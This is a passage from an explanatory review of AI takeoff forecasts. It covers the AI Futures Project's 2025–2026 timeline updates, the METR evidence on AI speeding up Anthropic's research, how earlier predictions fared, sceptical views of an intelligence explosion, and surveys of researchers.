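| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast's delay in December 2025 came mostly from correcting the model. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder became about five years later. About two of those years came from reducing the effect of AI on research before coding was fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated AI's help. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the computing power needed for experiments, and new estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

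The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecast dates were getting earlier again by spring. In August, the group gave most weight to a new way of forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The group adopted this method because nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough to replace a coding staff, or whether any finite horizon would be.

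An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

This is a better quantity to extrapolate than the time horizon, but the starting value was partly a guess. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported about 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives May 2029 and 4 gives September 2027.

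### The November 2026 forecast

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

The METR report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4%.

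The group then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways.

| What the method extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, improving at its recent pace | July to September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| How much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
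| The full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its effect would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The lower figure is no higher than the one the group used for May.

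The February date is the least convincing. The group got it by discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's figure, leaving a small and unusual set. Those simulations may be right, but the model gave that figure less than a 4% chance, so the model may be wrong in ways that affect them too. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model missed but reached no strong conclusion. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match the lower figure for May.

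The first row of the table is more informative because it assumes no further acceleration. If research taste has been improving at the estimated pace, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 without an intelligence explosion beforehand. The weak point is how research taste is measured, since agents have done badly on open-ended research questions.

Anthropic's redactions add to the doubt, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who found METR's report "missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when the companies first described their internal progress, and that some are now overreacting.

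### How earlier predictions fared

The most detailed check of the AI 2027 scenario comes from the group that wrote it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

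That average combines very different results. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's help with research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction pulled the average up. AI companies' revenue later overtook the prediction. The critic's point matters because AI's help with research drives the takeoff in the scenario. The group also changed its mind about this quantity more than any other in November, based on one report.

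Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra revisited her 14 January forecast that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's tasks became too easy to measure horizons that long, so her new forecast is hard to check. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, which had not happened by early December.

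These errors are not all in the same direction, so no simple correction will fix the next forecast. Lifland has twice set his dates later than his model's to allow for unknown mistakes, and he thinks this improved his 2025 forecast. In December 2025, he moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, but by spring he had reversed most of that change.

### Forecasts without an explosion

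Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop is far too weak and would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, with their generous estimate reaching more than half of the required strength. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

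Naam argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. His argument from diminishing returns still stands, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar one. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

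In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to become useful products and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Organisations change especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

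Slow adoption would not prevent a software intelligence explosion inside an AI company, because the explosion depends more on chips and researchers than on customers. Yudkowsky also expects that regulation and reluctance will at first keep AI from transforming the economy, but he draws the opposite conclusion about the danger. Ordinary economic growth over the next few years would therefore fit both views. They differ on whether a very capable AI system could get around the obstacles that slow everyone else.

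One of the lowest growth forecasts comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the savings on each one. This method leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, so his estimate is not evidence against a takeoff that begins with faster research.

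Some sceptics and believers disagree less than their reputations suggest. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, debated Kokotajlo in November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that even the lower probability warrants serious preparation.

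### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers give later dates than the takeoff models, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through. The survey also predates the recent acceleration.

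Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Computing power was the constraint raised most often, in 11 interviews.

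Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. But they also work for firms that benefit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Several academics said that colleagues might regard talk of an intelligence explosion as unserious, which could bias academics' answers toward skepticism.

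The sample cannot show how common these views are, because Field and colleagues invited only 182 people and recruited some of them for having published on self-improving AI. The study defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which each round is faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth". But if rounds keep getting faster and bring equal gains, growth would be faster than exponential, so a researcher who agreed with the definition may have expected either kind of growth.

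### Which forecasts contain a singularity

Some of these forecasts use equations that would reach infinity if nothing interrupted the growth, though none of the forecasters predicts that a real quantity will become infinite. The table separates these forecasts from those in which growth is fast but stays finite.

| Forecast | Growth it implies |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s takeoff model, and 38% of the December 2025 simulations | A finite-time singularity from software alone, until AI nears the limits of intelligence |
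| Davidson and Houlden, if r stays above 1 | The same, until software nears its limits |
| Davidson's 2023 central forecast | A fast takeoff lasting about three years |
| Yudkowsky | A sudden jump, with no need for infinite growth |
| Christiano | A continuous takeoff that could still take only a year or two |
| Research taste at its recent pace | A superhuman researcher in 2027 without further acceleration |
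| Naam | Rapid progress, but no self-sustaining explosion |
| Narayanan and Kapoor; Acemoglu | Neither a singularity nor a fast takeoff |

The AI Futures Project has since made a singularity harder to reach in its model. Until August 2026, the model applied software improvements without allowing time to train new AI systems with them. It now simulates those training runs, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. Setting a minimum length for the runs would remove the singularity from the model, though superintelligence could still arrive within months.

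The November forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. Both judgements are conditional on development continuing at full speed. If companies or governments slowed it down, as most of these forecasters want, a missed date would be little evidence of who was right.
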